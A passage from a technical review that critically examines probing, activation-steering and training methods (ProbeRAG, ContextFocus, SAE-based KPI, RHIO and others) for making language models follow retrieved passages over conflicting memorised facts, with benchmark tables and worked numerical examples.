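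This filter discards a passage when it finds a contradiction, whereas Gao and colleagues give the passage more weight. Either policy can use the signal because it contains no information about which source is right. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that when the model has no knowledge relevant to a question, its internal signals alone may not show whether the passage is correct.

### What Gao and colleagues saw

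In the first version of their paper, Gao and colleagues collected about 700 samples for six models. They elicited each model's answer to a question from memory and had another language model write a statement that contradicted it. They then gave each model the agreeing and contradicting statements separately and recorded hidden states from its last layer. They plotted these states with t-SNE, which maps long vectors to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours close. The statements that agreed with memory and those that conflicted with it formed distinct clusters.

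Gao and colleagues conclude in the final version that the two kinds of statement are linearly separable. They also find that irrelevant text blurs the separation. They describe this as a rise in the entropy of the hidden states but give no entropy values. The divergence they measured between the two groups at each layer did not grow steadily with depth. A steady rise would have better fitted the first version's account, in which the model combines knowledge progressively, from tokens to sentences to whole passages.

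Two groups of hidden states are linearly separable if some weighted sum of the numbers in each state is above a threshold for every state in one group and below it for every state in the other. A t-SNE plot can't establish this because t-SNE distorts the space nonlinearly when it reduces it to two dimensions. Even linear separability would prove little in a sample of this size. A Llama-3.1-8B hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so some weighted sum will separate the two groups in almost any set of up to 4,097 states, even if the groups are assigned at random.

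The earlier papers support Gao and colleagues' claim better than their own plot does, because they measure accuracy on questions not used in training. Zhao and colleagues' probe and Zeng and colleagues' PCA classifier are both linear, and both reach about 90% on such questions, so those datasets do contain a nearly linear signal. The clusters in the plot could instead reflect which model wrote the statements, since the aligned ones came from the model itself and the conflicting ones came from a different model.

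### How ProbeRAG works

ProbeRAG, which the first version of the paper calls CLEAR, turns the conflict signal into a working system. It answers a question in four steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the retrieved text into statements that each contain one fact. A sentence about the footballer Riyad Mahrez, for example, becomes three statements, on his Algerian descent, his position at Leicester City and his place in Algeria's national team.
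2. A small encoder model turns the question and the statements into vectors, and the system keeps the ten statements most similar to the question.
3. The language model reads each of the ten by itself, and the probe estimates from the hidden state whether the statement conflicts with the model's memory. If the estimate exceeds 0.5, the system places a marker before and after the statement.
4. A fine-tuned copy of the language model answers the question from the marked statements.

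The probe is a three-layer neural network. Gao and colleagues trained it on 1,000 items from MQuAKE, a dataset for research on editing the facts stored in models. The dataset pairs true facts with edited versions, and the researchers assume that every edited fact conflicts with the model's memory.

For the last step they fine-tuned the model on 13,500 ConFiQA examples, using a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training minimizes

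L = (1 − λ) × L_CE + λ × L_Attn

L_CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. It is the average of −log p over the tokens of the correct answer, where p is the probability that the model gave each token. L_Attn is small when the model attends to the flagged statements. If a_ij is the attention weight that token i gives to an earlier token j (or to itself), then

L_Attn = average of (1 − a_ij) over all pairs in which token j belongs to a flagged statement

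λ sets the relative weight of the two loss terms, and Gao and colleagues used 0.1. Suppose the model assigns two answer tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and a later token's attention weights on two flagged tokens are 0.1 and 0.3. Then L_CE is 0.46, L_Attn is 0.80, and the total is 0.49. Training can lower the total by making the right answer more likely or by shifting attention toward the flagged text.

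The attention term has a narrow range under this definition. The attention weights from each token sum to 1, so if 20 tokens are flagged, their average weight can't exceed 0.05, and the term stays between 0.95 and 1 for later tokens. But Gao and colleagues report that training raised the weights on flagged text from about 0.14–0.23 to 0.31–0.61, so they probably summed or rescaled the weights first. Much of the added attention may have come from the markers, whose weights fell from 0.61–0.85 to 0.23–0.46.

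In one of the paper's examples, a FaithEval question concerns the most likely result of testing different building designs under earthquake conditions. The common-knowledge answer is safer buildings, but in the passage the main benefit is faster construction. The probe flagged that statement and another about techniques that shorten building times by up to 30%. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then gave the answer faithful to the passage, that buildings will be built faster.

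### Scores against the best rivals

Gao and colleagues compared ProbeRAG with prompts, decoding rules and three trained methods, Context-DPO, CANOE and ParamMute. These are its EM scores next to the highest that any of the three trained rivals reached on each test, in percent:

| Model | Method | FaithEval | ConFiQA QA | ConFiQA MR | ConFiQA MC | SQuAD with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
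| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | best trained rival | 56.3 | 77.7 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ProbeRAG | 64.4 | 91.7 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | best trained rival | 60.2 | 86.5 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | ProbeRAG | 61.6 | 94.3 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 55.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | best trained rival | 45.2 | 91.2 | 82.1 | 85.7 | 43.8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | ProbeRAG | 62.9 | 93.7 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 53.6 |

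ProbeRAG leads in every comparison, but three of the five tests come from ConFiQA, which also supplied the training examples for all the trained methods. FaithEval and SQuAD are better evidence of how ProbeRAG handles unfamiliar data, and its lead there ranges from 1.4 to 17.7 points. Some of that lead comes from answer format, since on FaithEval ProbeRAG raised Mistral's EM by 25 points over the plain prompt but its F1 by only 6.

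Decoding rules, which need no training, do about as well as ProbeRAG on one test. With Qwen3-8B on SQuAD with conflicts, AdaCAD reaches an F1 of 72.6 compared with ProbeRAG's 71.5, and COIECD's EM is half a point below ProbeRAG's.

ProbeRAG's results are less favorable with two other models. On FaithEval, its EM with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 48.9%, behind Context-DPO (50.2%) and CANOE (53.9%), while with Llama-2-7B-chat it scored 2 points higher than CANOE in EM but 2 points lower in F1. ProbeRAG kept its lead on SQuAD with both models, and on ConFiQA it lost to CANOE in only one comparison, by half a point of EM.

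Gao and colleagues criticize external methods for needing a lot of data, but the criticism also applies to ProbeRAG. It uses 13,500 training examples for the language model and 1,000 for the probe, whereas CANOE uses 10,000.

### What each part contributes

To see which parts matter, Gao and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without pruning, the system splits the passage into its original sentences and keeps them all. Without conflict detection, nothing carries a flag, so the attention loss disappears too and the model gets only ordinary fine-tuning on the statements. In the version that they call "without fine-tuning", the model still gets ordinary fine-tuning and the markers, but no attention loss. The table gives EM in percent, with the three ConFiQA tests averaged:

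| Model | Version | FaithEval | ConFiQA average | SQuAD with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | original model, plain prompt | 53.1 | 37.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no conflict detection | 47.6 | 81.9 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no attention loss | 50.9 | 82.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no pruning | 48.4 | 82.6 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | full ProbeRAG | 64.4 | 88.8 | 53.3 |
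| Qwen3-8B | original model, plain prompt | 23.8 | 56.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | no conflict detection | 49.8 | 85.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | no attention loss | 54.2 | 85.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | no pruning | 50.9 | 86.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | full ProbeRAG | 61.6 | 91.0 | 55.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | original model, plain prompt | 37.7 | 26.0 | 37.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | no conflict detection | 56.4 | 84.4 | 47.6 |
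| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | no attention loss | 57.6 | 81.8 | 49.8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | no pruning | 58.5 | 85.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | full ProbeRAG | 62.9 | 90.5 | 53.6 |

On ConFiQA, the version without conflict detection keeps 85 to 91% of the full system's gain over the original model, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the probe. Training on examples like the test questions, with the passage already cut into short statements, is enough to produce that share of the gain.

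The probe seems to matter more outside ConFiQA. On both FaithEval and SQuAD, Llama scores well above the original model with the full system, but below it when the probe is removed. This is the best evidence in the paper that the conflict signal helps with unfamiliar data. But Llama also falls below the original model when either of the other two parts is removed instead, so the system appears to help only with all three parts in place. The parts may depend on each other this much, but chance may also explain the drops, since training runs can differ by several points and the tables give no range over repeated runs.

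Gao and colleagues call conflict detection the most important module. Averaged over all five tests and three models, removing it lowers scores by 7.3 points, compared with 7.2 for the attention loss and 6.4 for pruning. But removing conflict detection also removes the attention loss, so the markers add almost nothing on their own. After fine-tuning, the probe therefore helps mainly by identifying the text that the attention loss should favor.

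GPT-4o and the encoder do the pruning without using the model's hidden states. Without pruning, ProbeRAG scores below CANOE on FaithEval and SQuAD for both Llama and Qwen. So its lead on unfamiliar data depends as much on an external component as on the internal one, except with Mistral.

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues added markers to the prompt of a model that hadn't had this training, and its EM rose from 38.1% to 55.4%. The full system reached 85.9%, or 71.4% without the markers. A user who can run the probe could therefore get part of the benefit without fine-tuning the language model.

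Accuracy is sensitive to λ, the weight of the attention loss. Llama's accuracy rises from 55.2% at λ = 0 to 64.4% at 0.1, then falls to 20.1% at 0.7. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to the model concentrating too much on conflicting statements and neglecting the question and the rest of the context. They recommend values from 0.1 to 0.3, but Mistral's accuracy at 0.2 and 0.3 (59.8% and 55.9%) is lower than with no attention loss (63.1%).

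Qwen's figures are harder to reconcile with the theory. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 60.4% while its attention to flagged text fell from 0.115 to 0.022. Unless one of these values is a misprint, something other than added attention improved the answers.

### Whether the probe detects conflict

Llama's probe classified 97.3% of MQuAKE test items correctly and between 82% and 88% on other datasets. That is respectable for a classifier trained on 1,000 examples, but it would still produce false alarms. If one of the ten statements conflicts with the model's memory, and the probe is right 85% of the time on both conflicting and non-conflicting statements, it will flag the conflicting one 85% of the time. It will also flag an average of 1.35 of the other nine, so most flags will be wrong.

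There is also some doubt about what the probe has learned. Gao and colleagues don't discuss the problem, which follows from their choice of training data. In MQuAKE, an edited fact is false, it usually contradicts what the model remembers, and it often pairs names that rarely occur together. A probe could separate the two classes by any of these properties. They come apart in the situations that matter most in practice:

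| Statement | False | Contradicts memory | What a conflict probe should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact about a famous person | yes | yes | flag it |
| New price that replaces one the model learned | no | yes | flag it |
| Edited fact about a person the model knows nothing about | yes | no | leave it |
| True but surprising fact the model knows | no | no | leave it |

Tests built by editing well-known facts contain mostly the first kind of statement, so a probe could score well on them by detecting falsehood or oddity rather than knowledge conflicts. A falsehood detector might miss the new price. The earthquake example raises the same question, because it is not obvious which memory the claim about faster building times contradicts, and the probe did not mark a similar statement, that optimizing construction speed guarantees resilience.

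A better test would label each statement separately for each model. Researchers could ask the model each question without a passage, keep the questions it answers consistently, and call a statement conflicting only if it disagrees with the model's answer. True statements that contradict a mistaken memory would be especially useful, because a probe that flagged them and ignored false statements about people the model doesn't know would be detecting conflict.

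### Whether a text-based detector would do as well

Gao and colleagues compared probes of different strength by varying their size and the amount of training data. More accurate probes gave final answers with higher F1. A probe that flagged statements at random did about as well as no probe, so ProbeRAG's gain doesn't come simply from having markers in the prompt or from training the model to attend to whatever is between them.

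Gao and colleagues don't show that the flags have to come from hidden states. If accuracy is what matters, an equally accurate text-based detector should produce the same gain. They didn't test one in place of the probe, so their experiments can't separate the value of knowing where the conflicts are from the value of using hidden states to find them.

Several existing methods could supply the flags for ProbeRAG's attention loss. The simplest is to have the model answer the question without the passage, which Accept-or-Repair already does to obtain the remembered answer, and then compare that answer with each statement. FaithfulRAG, from Zhang and colleagues, has the model write out what it remembers as separate facts. Gao and colleagues included FaithfulRAG in their comparison, but as a complete system with its own way of answering. *Efficient Prior-Guided Reasoning for Robust Retrieval-Augmented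 Generation under Conflicts*, from Yuan, Huang and colleagues, also draws out the model's own knowledge and uses it to guide reasoning about the retrieved documents.

A text classifier trained on the same 1,000 MQuAKE items would test whether the probe's score depends on the model's memory. The classifier would have no access to that memory, so if it came close to 97.3%, the probe's score would be weak evidence that the probe relies on it. Zeng and colleagues' poor results from prompting suggest that a 7-billion-parameter model is bad at reporting its own conflicts when asked directly. But they didn't test comparing the model's answer from memory with the passage, which doesn't rely on the model's self-assessment.

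### How far this amounts to a diagnosis

Gao and colleagues claim that hidden states reveal how a model "thinks" rather than what it does. They contrast their approach with earlier work that used logits or activation patterns, which they regard as other forms of output, and they cite Zeng and colleagues as an example. This misdescribes Zeng and colleagues' work, because their classifiers read hidden states. In the first version of Gao and colleagues' paper, the probe used hidden states from the last layer. Little processing separates these from the logits, so the contrast is also weak there. Zeng and colleagues found that some middle layers worked better than the last one for detecting contradictions.

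More importantly, the probe checks each statement by itself, before the model processes it together with the question. It flags a statement that seems to conflict with the model's memory, and the flag is the same whether the model then follows the passage or ignores it. The flag therefore can't explain why the model answered 1922. The probe could still find the statement that contains 1971 and direct the model's attention to it, which is a sensible way to treat the problem without knowing its cause.

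Zhao and colleagues' two probes come closer to showing why a model answers from memory instead of the passage, because they read the hidden state after the model has processed both the passage and the question. If the conflict probe gives no signal in such a case, the model probably didn't detect the contradiction. A strong signal means that the model detected it but still favored its memory. Counting these two cases would show which failure is more common and which remedy suits it, but Zhao and colleagues report each probe's accuracy separately and don't combine the two.

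## Changing the model's internal activity

Zhao and colleagues' probe could often predict from a hidden state whether Llama-3-8B would answer from the passage or from its memory, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Later layers may not use much of what a hidden state contains, and the signal may be a by-product of whatever caused the model's choice. To find out, researchers have to change the model's internal activity while keeping the prompt the same, and see whether the answer changes. They also need a control, such as a change of the same size in a random direction, because any large enough disturbance can alter an answer.

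A signal is readable if a probe can use it to predict what the model will do, and causal if changing it changes what the model does. A detector needs only a readable signal, but steering alters hidden states during generation, so it needs a causal one.

### How a steering vector works

The basic recipe starts with two groups of cases, those in which the model follows the passage and those in which it follows its memory. The method records the hidden state at one layer in every case, usually at the last token of the prompt, and takes the difference between the group averages:

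v = average hidden state when following the passage − average hidden state when following memory

When the model answers a new question, the method replaces its hidden state h at that layer with

h′ = h + m × v

where m is the strength. A negative m pushes the model toward its memory.

To illustrate the steps, suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the later layers subtract 2 from the first number to get the logit of 1971 minus the logit of 1922. They ignore the second number.

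| Cases | Hidden states | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the passage | (3, 5) and (5, 7) | (4, 6) |
| Followed memory | (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 3) | (1, 2) |

The steering vector is (3, 4). If a new question produces the hidden state (1, 2), the logit difference is −1, and 1971 has a probability of 0.27 if only the two answers are possible. Adding the steering vector at a strength of 0.5 changes the hidden state to (2.5, 4) and raises the probability to 0.62. A strength of 1 raises it to 0.88.

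A probe could separate the two groups using the second number alone, since it is at least 5 in both passage-following cases and at most 3 in the others. But adding 4 to only that number gives (1, 6) and leaves the logit difference at −1. The second number therefore predicts whether the model follows the passage but does not affect it. The steering vector still changes this number, because the subtraction keeps every difference between the two groups. In a real model, such extra changes can disturb other parts of the answer.

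### ContextFocus

*ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) creates the two groups with prompts instead of sorting answers. One prompt contains the passage, the question and an instruction to rely on the passage, and the other contains only the question. It averages the difference over 1,501 NQ-Swap questions, using 20 wordings of the instruction so that the vector doesn't depend on a particular phrase. Anand and colleagues tried each layer on 200 other NQ-Swap questions and found that the best was layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 11 in Mistral-7B and layer 32 in Llama-3.1-70B. *ContextFocus* adds the vector at that layer, with a strength of 2, for every token of the answer.

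Both the passage and the instruction contribute to the vector. Without steering, 55.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers on NQ-Swap contained the passage's answer. A vector made from the effect of the passage alone raised this to 67.0%, one made from the effect of the instruction alone raised it to 64.0%, and the combined vector raised it to 75.4%.

Anand and colleagues compared ContextFocus with COIECD, Context-DPO and Zhou and colleagues' opinion-and-instruction prompt, but not with CAD. These are the shares of responses on ConFiQA that gave the passage's answer without negating it, in percent:

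| Model | Method | QA | MR | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | plain prompt | 35.3 | 30.2 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | COIECD | 35.5 | 34.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | opinion and instruction | 70.4 | 36.9 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Context-DPO | 58.4 | 57.5 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ContextFocus | 70.9 | 54.5 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ContextFocus, opinion and instruction | 77.5 | 48.9 | 48.6 |
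| Mistral-7B | plain prompt | 58.9 | 29.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral-7B | COIECD | 62.1 | 32.9 | 25.9 |
| Mistral-7B | opinion and instruction | 66.3 | 42.0 | 37.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Context-DPO | 72.9 | 42.2 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B | ContextFocus | 67.8 | 40.5 | 35.1 |
| Mistral-7B | ContextFocus, opinion and instruction | 75.1 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | plain prompt | 47.3 | 37.1 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | opinion and instruction | 64.0 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
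| Llama-3.1-70B | ContextFocus | 65.9 | 47.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ContextFocus, opinion and instruction | 74.7 | 54.5 | 53.4 |

Steering with ContextFocus beats the plain prompt in every comparison, but rewriting the prompt beats steering on both sets of multi-step questions with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B. Combining the two techniques usually works better than using either alone, except with Llama-3.1-8B, where the combination scores about 5 points lower on multi-step questions than steering alone. When Anand and colleagues used the opinion-and-instruction prompt with Context-DPO too, Context-DPO scored higher than ContextFocus in all six comparisons.

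They checked steered answers for repetition but didn't measure accuracy on ordinary passages, so steering's effect on that accuracy is unknown. One of their examples suggests that steering can help when the passage doesn't contain the answer. The passage describes the first Harry Potter book, and the question is about a prophecy in a later one. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a paragraph from memory without steering, but when steered at a strength of 1, it replied that the text doesn't mention the prophecy.

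### One direction for many conflicts

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, tested whether a single vector works across many kinds of conflict. They kept questions that a model answered correctly from memory in five phrasings but got wrong after reading a false passage, and compared the average hidden states with and without the passage. They chose the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions, rather than trying every layer, and changed the hidden state only at the last token of the prompt.

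Steering four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters toward the passage raised the share of responses that gave only the passage's answer by 6 to 19 percentage points on NQ-Swap and by 5 to 15 points on MacNoise, another set with altered passages. Lou and colleagues compared their method with eight others, but not with prompting or CAD. They mark their own method as the best for Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Swap, although they report 55.5% for it and 56.8% for ContextFocus.

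They then used the NQ-Swap vector on other tasks. Scores rose by 5 to 20 points on RGB, which has 100 questions with counterfactual passages, and by 1 to 3 points on CRAG, whose web passages can be outdated or only partly relevant. The RGB result is hard to interpret because Lou and colleagues define positive strengths as pushing toward memory, but their RGB examples show models switching from the true answer to the passage's false one at positive strengths. They don't explain this inconsistency.

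It is also unclear how much of the vector relates to conflict. Lou and colleagues made similar vectors from passages that agreed with the model's memory and from irrelevant passages. Their cosine similarity to the original was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction, so most of the original vector probably reflects just the presence of a passage. The remainder still matters, because on MacNoise the conflict vector raised the share of passage answers from 27.4% to 44.5%, while the agreement vector raised it to 31.2% and the irrelevant-passage vector to 34.0%.

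Steering toward the passage substantially reduced ordinary performance. With no conflicting passage in the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to between 85.5% and 91.7% on four question sets. Accuracy started at 100% because Lou and colleagues kept only questions that the model already answered correctly.

Conflicts between two passages require a different vector. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) uses steering to reduce a model's bias toward evidence in certain positions.

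### Steering with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a way to leave the passengers out. It is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state h as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from the list:

z = f(h × W_enc + b_enc)

reconstructed h = z × W_dec + b_dec

The W and b terms are learned weights, and f sets weak features to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for a single concept or habit. Each row of W_dec is the vector for one feature, so adding a multiple of that row to the hidden state turns the feature up.

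To choose which features to change, SPARE, from *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, ranks them by mutual information, a measure of how well a feature's activity predicts whether the model will follow the passage. It then changes a large batch of them at once. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that many features in such a batch have little effect on the answer. In two layers of Gemma-2-9B, changing some single features corrected more answers than changing the whole batch. A feature can predict the model's choice without influencing it, so mutual information can rank such a feature above one that controls the answer.

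Their own method, Key Path Identification (KPI), therefore adds interventions to the selection:

1. In each layer, KPI takes the ten highest-ranked features that are more active when the model follows the passage.
2. It turns up each of them separately and records which five features in each affected layer rise the most.
3. It favors features that many others activate, on the theory that they are where several influences meet.
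4. It tests these features one at a time on 200 questions, finds the layer with the most effective one, and steers the chosen features in that layer and earlier ones.

This leaves 8 to 15 features, depending on the model and question set. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested KPI on questions that the model had first answered from memory despite a conflicting passage, so the scores are roughly the share of errors corrected. They also measured accuracy on passages without conflict, using questions that the model had answered correctly. These are averages for Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, in percent:

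| Method | NQ-Swap, errors corrected | MacNoise, errors corrected | NQ-Swap, no conflict | MacNoise, no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.3 | 2.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Three demonstrations | 17.5 | 10.9 | not reported | not reported |
| CAD | 11.4 | 16.2 | not reported | not reported |
| SPARE | 62.4 | 51.0 | 83.2 | 86.7 |
| KPI | 67.6 | 66.1 | 97.4 | 95.8 |

KPI corrects far more errors than CAD or the demonstrations. It lowers scores on ordinary passages by about 3 points, compared with about 15 for SPARE. The paper's claimed 18% improvement over SPARE is relative and amounts to 10 points. More than half of that gain comes from Gemma-2-9B on MacNoise, where SPARE steered poorly chosen layers.

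The prompt baseline is weaker than it could be because it uses only three counterfactual demonstrations, far fewer than Zhou and colleagues used. These replace the standard prompt's three ordinary demonstrations, the kind that made a model less faithful in their tests. CAD's low score is less surprising, since CAD also left most NQ-Swap errors uncorrected in Lee and colleagues' tests. Accept-or-Repair would have been a stronger external method to compare against, but it appeared later.

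Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested KPI on FaithEval, keeping the features and strengths they had chosen on the simpler tests. KPI raised accuracy by 6 to 13 points, while SPARE lowered it in five of six cases, once from 48.0% to 11.1%. KPI had small side effects, including a drop of 1 to 5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Among other effects, the most useful features in Gemma-2-9B increased attention to the answer's words in the passage. This fits the finding of Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, that models are distracted when certain attention heads give relevant text too little weight. Their method intervenes on attention directly.

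### Setting the strength

All these methods need a strength, and the useful range can be narrow. Anand and colleagues varied it on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Strength | Passage's answer (%) | Remembered answer (%) | Visibly repetitive responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 60.3 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 24.3 | 5.0 | 52.9 |

Above a strength of 2, the model's output breaks down. It gives fewer answers from the passage but does not return to answering from memory.

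A strength that suits one model may be useless for another. In Zhang, Sun and colleagues' comparison, another SAE method, STA, needed a strength of 65 for Gemma-2-9B on NQ-Swap and 2 for both Llama models. They expressed KPI's strengths relative to each feature's largest known activation, which narrowed the range to 0.9 to 1.5, but they still tuned the value for each model and question set.

A vector that Anand and colleagues made from ConFiQA's own training questions did worse on ConFiQA than their vector from NQ-Swap. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of passage answers on multi-conflict questions was 25.6% with the ConFiQA vector and 53.3% with the NQ-Swap vector. They don't comment on the gap. It may have arisen because they had chosen the layer and strength for the NQ-Swap vector.

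Broken outputs can also make steering look better than it is. Lou and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on a set of synthetic conflicts called ParaConflict, and steering raised the share of responses that gave the passage's answer from 81.8% to 98.8%. But the first figure covers 1,711 valid responses and the second only 1,292, so the number of responses with the passage's answer fell from about 1,400 to about 1,276. They don't define a valid response, so there may be a harmless explanation for the missing 419, but a user would probably count them as failures.

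Small models may be harder to steer because their hidden states are shorter. SmolLM3-3B's contain 2,048 numbers, compared with 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) suggests that different signals are more likely to interfere with each other in shorter states. The paper also finds that the direction separating true from false statements changes with the text in the prompt. If the direction for choosing between passage and memory changes too, a fixed vector will fit some prompts better than others.

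### Readable signals that don't control the answer

Successful steering shows that pushing along a direction can change the answer, but the unedited model may still choose between passage and memory in some other way. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tests this by swapping naturally occurring values between two prompts. Both prompts make the same false claim, for example that grass is purple, but one states it as definite and the other as an unverified rumor. Models follow the definite version much more often.

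Shih and colleagues first found a direction for authority by subtracting the average hidden state for rumors from the average for definite statements, using only claims that were true. For each pair of false claims, they then measured how far each hidden state lay along this direction and gave each prompt the other's value, leaving the rest of the hidden state alone. They repeated this at eight layers. If high and low are the shares of definite and rumored claims that the model follows, and high* and low* are the shares after the exchange, then

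gap closed = [(low* − low) + (high − high*)] / (high − low)

The exchange closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while exchanges along random directions closed almost none. The unedited models therefore seem to use this signal. But the formula adds the effects of both swaps, so a complete exchange of behavior would score 200%. On average, each swap reproduced only 15 to 34% of authority's effect, so most of the effect comes from other parts of the hidden state or other routes through the model.

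The direction also depends on the subject. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from the same kind of question closed 57% of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, while one learned from colors closed 9%.

A further test by Shih and colleagues, on facts about US states and countries, shows most clearly that a direction can identify authority accurately but have little effect on answers. The authority direction from either subject identified high-authority prompts in the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But changing hidden states along that direction barely affected the answers. The largest effects at any layer were 0.014 and 0.038, whereas authority itself shifted the share of claims the model followed by 0.45 and 0.49. The researchers intervened at only one layer at a time, compared with eight in the color test, so a broader intervention might have done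 more.

A direction can also influence a model's answer without representing what it is named for. When Shih and colleagues exchanged values along a second direction as well, the effect on color questions roughly doubled. But pairs of directions built from randomly shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 trials, so the second direction may not represent authority.

These experiments explain how models choose a source. They don't offer a remedy for unfaithful answers, so they include no comparison with prompts or CAD and no test of ordinary performance. They matter less for ProbeRAG than for steering, because ProbeRAG's attention loss uses the probe only to find conflicting text. The probe's signal has to be accurate for that, but the model itself doesn't have to use it.

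### Training guided by internal activity

Internal signals can also guide training. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduce RHIO in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*. The method builds on retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy information from the prompt. As the researchers switched off more of these heads in Llama-2 models, long answers became less faithful. Switching off other heads at random, as a control, made no significant difference, so the experiment is causal evidence that retrieval heads contribute to faithfulness.

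RHIO uses the damage to produce training data. With the top 100 retrieval heads switched off, a model writes unfaithful answers whose errors resemble those it makes on its own. Training then teaches the model to write a faithful answer after one special marker and an unfaithful answer after another. The loss is

L = −log p(faithful answer | first marker) − log p(unfaithful answer | second marker)

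with the question and documents in both prompts. When the trained model answers a question, RHIO applies the CAD formula to its scores under the two markers, with a strength of 0.2. The passage is present on both sides, so RHIO subtracts the tendency to misuse documents, whereas CAD subtracts what the model would say without any.

On five sets of questions that need long answers, a factuality checker found support for an average of 82.4% of Llama-2-7B's statements with RHIO, compared with 73.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama-2-13B, the figures were 83.8% and 74.4%. GPT-4o scored 82.3% when prompted to answer faithfully. The main comparison doesn't include CAD.

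The better-supported answers were also less complete on some questions. On ELI5, the share of the reference answer's claims that appeared in the response fell from 47.9% to 42.1% for the smaller model and from 47.7% to 42.8% for the larger one. Similarity to the reference answer also fell on two other sets and rose on the remaining two. Some of the gain in support may come from copying, since Pham and colleagues found that such checkers are more likely to accept copied sentences.

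ParamMute works on memory instead. It identifies feed-forward layers that are unusually active when a model gives unfaithful answers, reduces their activity, and trains the model to rely more on retrieved text. In outline, its change to an affected layer is

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + s × feed-forward output

where s is less than 1. Feed-forward layers do more than recall facts, so this could also damage other abilities. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, ParamMute's average EM was below CANOE's for all three models, although CANOE only rewards output and uses no knowledge of which layers store facts.

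RAGognizer adds a detection head to the generator and trains the two together. The head is a small classifier that uses the generator's hidden states to detect unsupported text. An ordinary probe leaves those hidden states unchanged, but joint training can change them so that unsupported text becomes easier to detect. This may also change what the model writes, though easier detection doesn't guarantee more faithful answers. To show that the detection head improves generation, researchers have to compare the same training with and without it.

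These methods are hard to classify as external or internal. RHIO requires access to attention heads while producing training data, but the finished model requires access only to logits, like any contrastive decoder. ParamMute's change to the feed-forward layers remains in place when the model is in use. In *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Bai, Tong and colleagues study models that send each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks. They identify the subnetworks that make the most use of the prompt and base their fine-tuning on them. The training signal can be ordinary text, but internal activity determines where it is applied.

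Some decoding rules also require access to the model's internal activity. DAGCD, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues present in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, adjusts token choices as CAD does, but it bases the adjustments on attention weights and the model's uncertainty in a single run. Someone who can see only token probabilities could therefore use CAD but not DAGCD.

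## Do hidden states reveal more than the text?

The argument for reading hidden states is that text checkers make mistakes, which hidden states may help to correct. If a text checker were perfect, hidden states would add nothing to detection. An answer is unfaithful if the passage doesn't support it, so a perfect checker could find every unfaithful answer without access to the model that wrote it.

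A model's hidden states depend only on its weights and the text it has processed, so anyone with the weights can recreate the states behind an answer by running the prompt and the answer through the model again, apart from small rounding differences. The states can still be useful in two ways. First, a capable model relates the answer to the passage as it reads, and its hidden states may contain the result in a form that a simple classifier can use. This could be any capable model, including an observer, which reads the answer but didn't write it. Second, the states may show that a claim came from the model's memory. That evidence has to come from the generator, the model that wrote the answer.

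### Checkers that read only text

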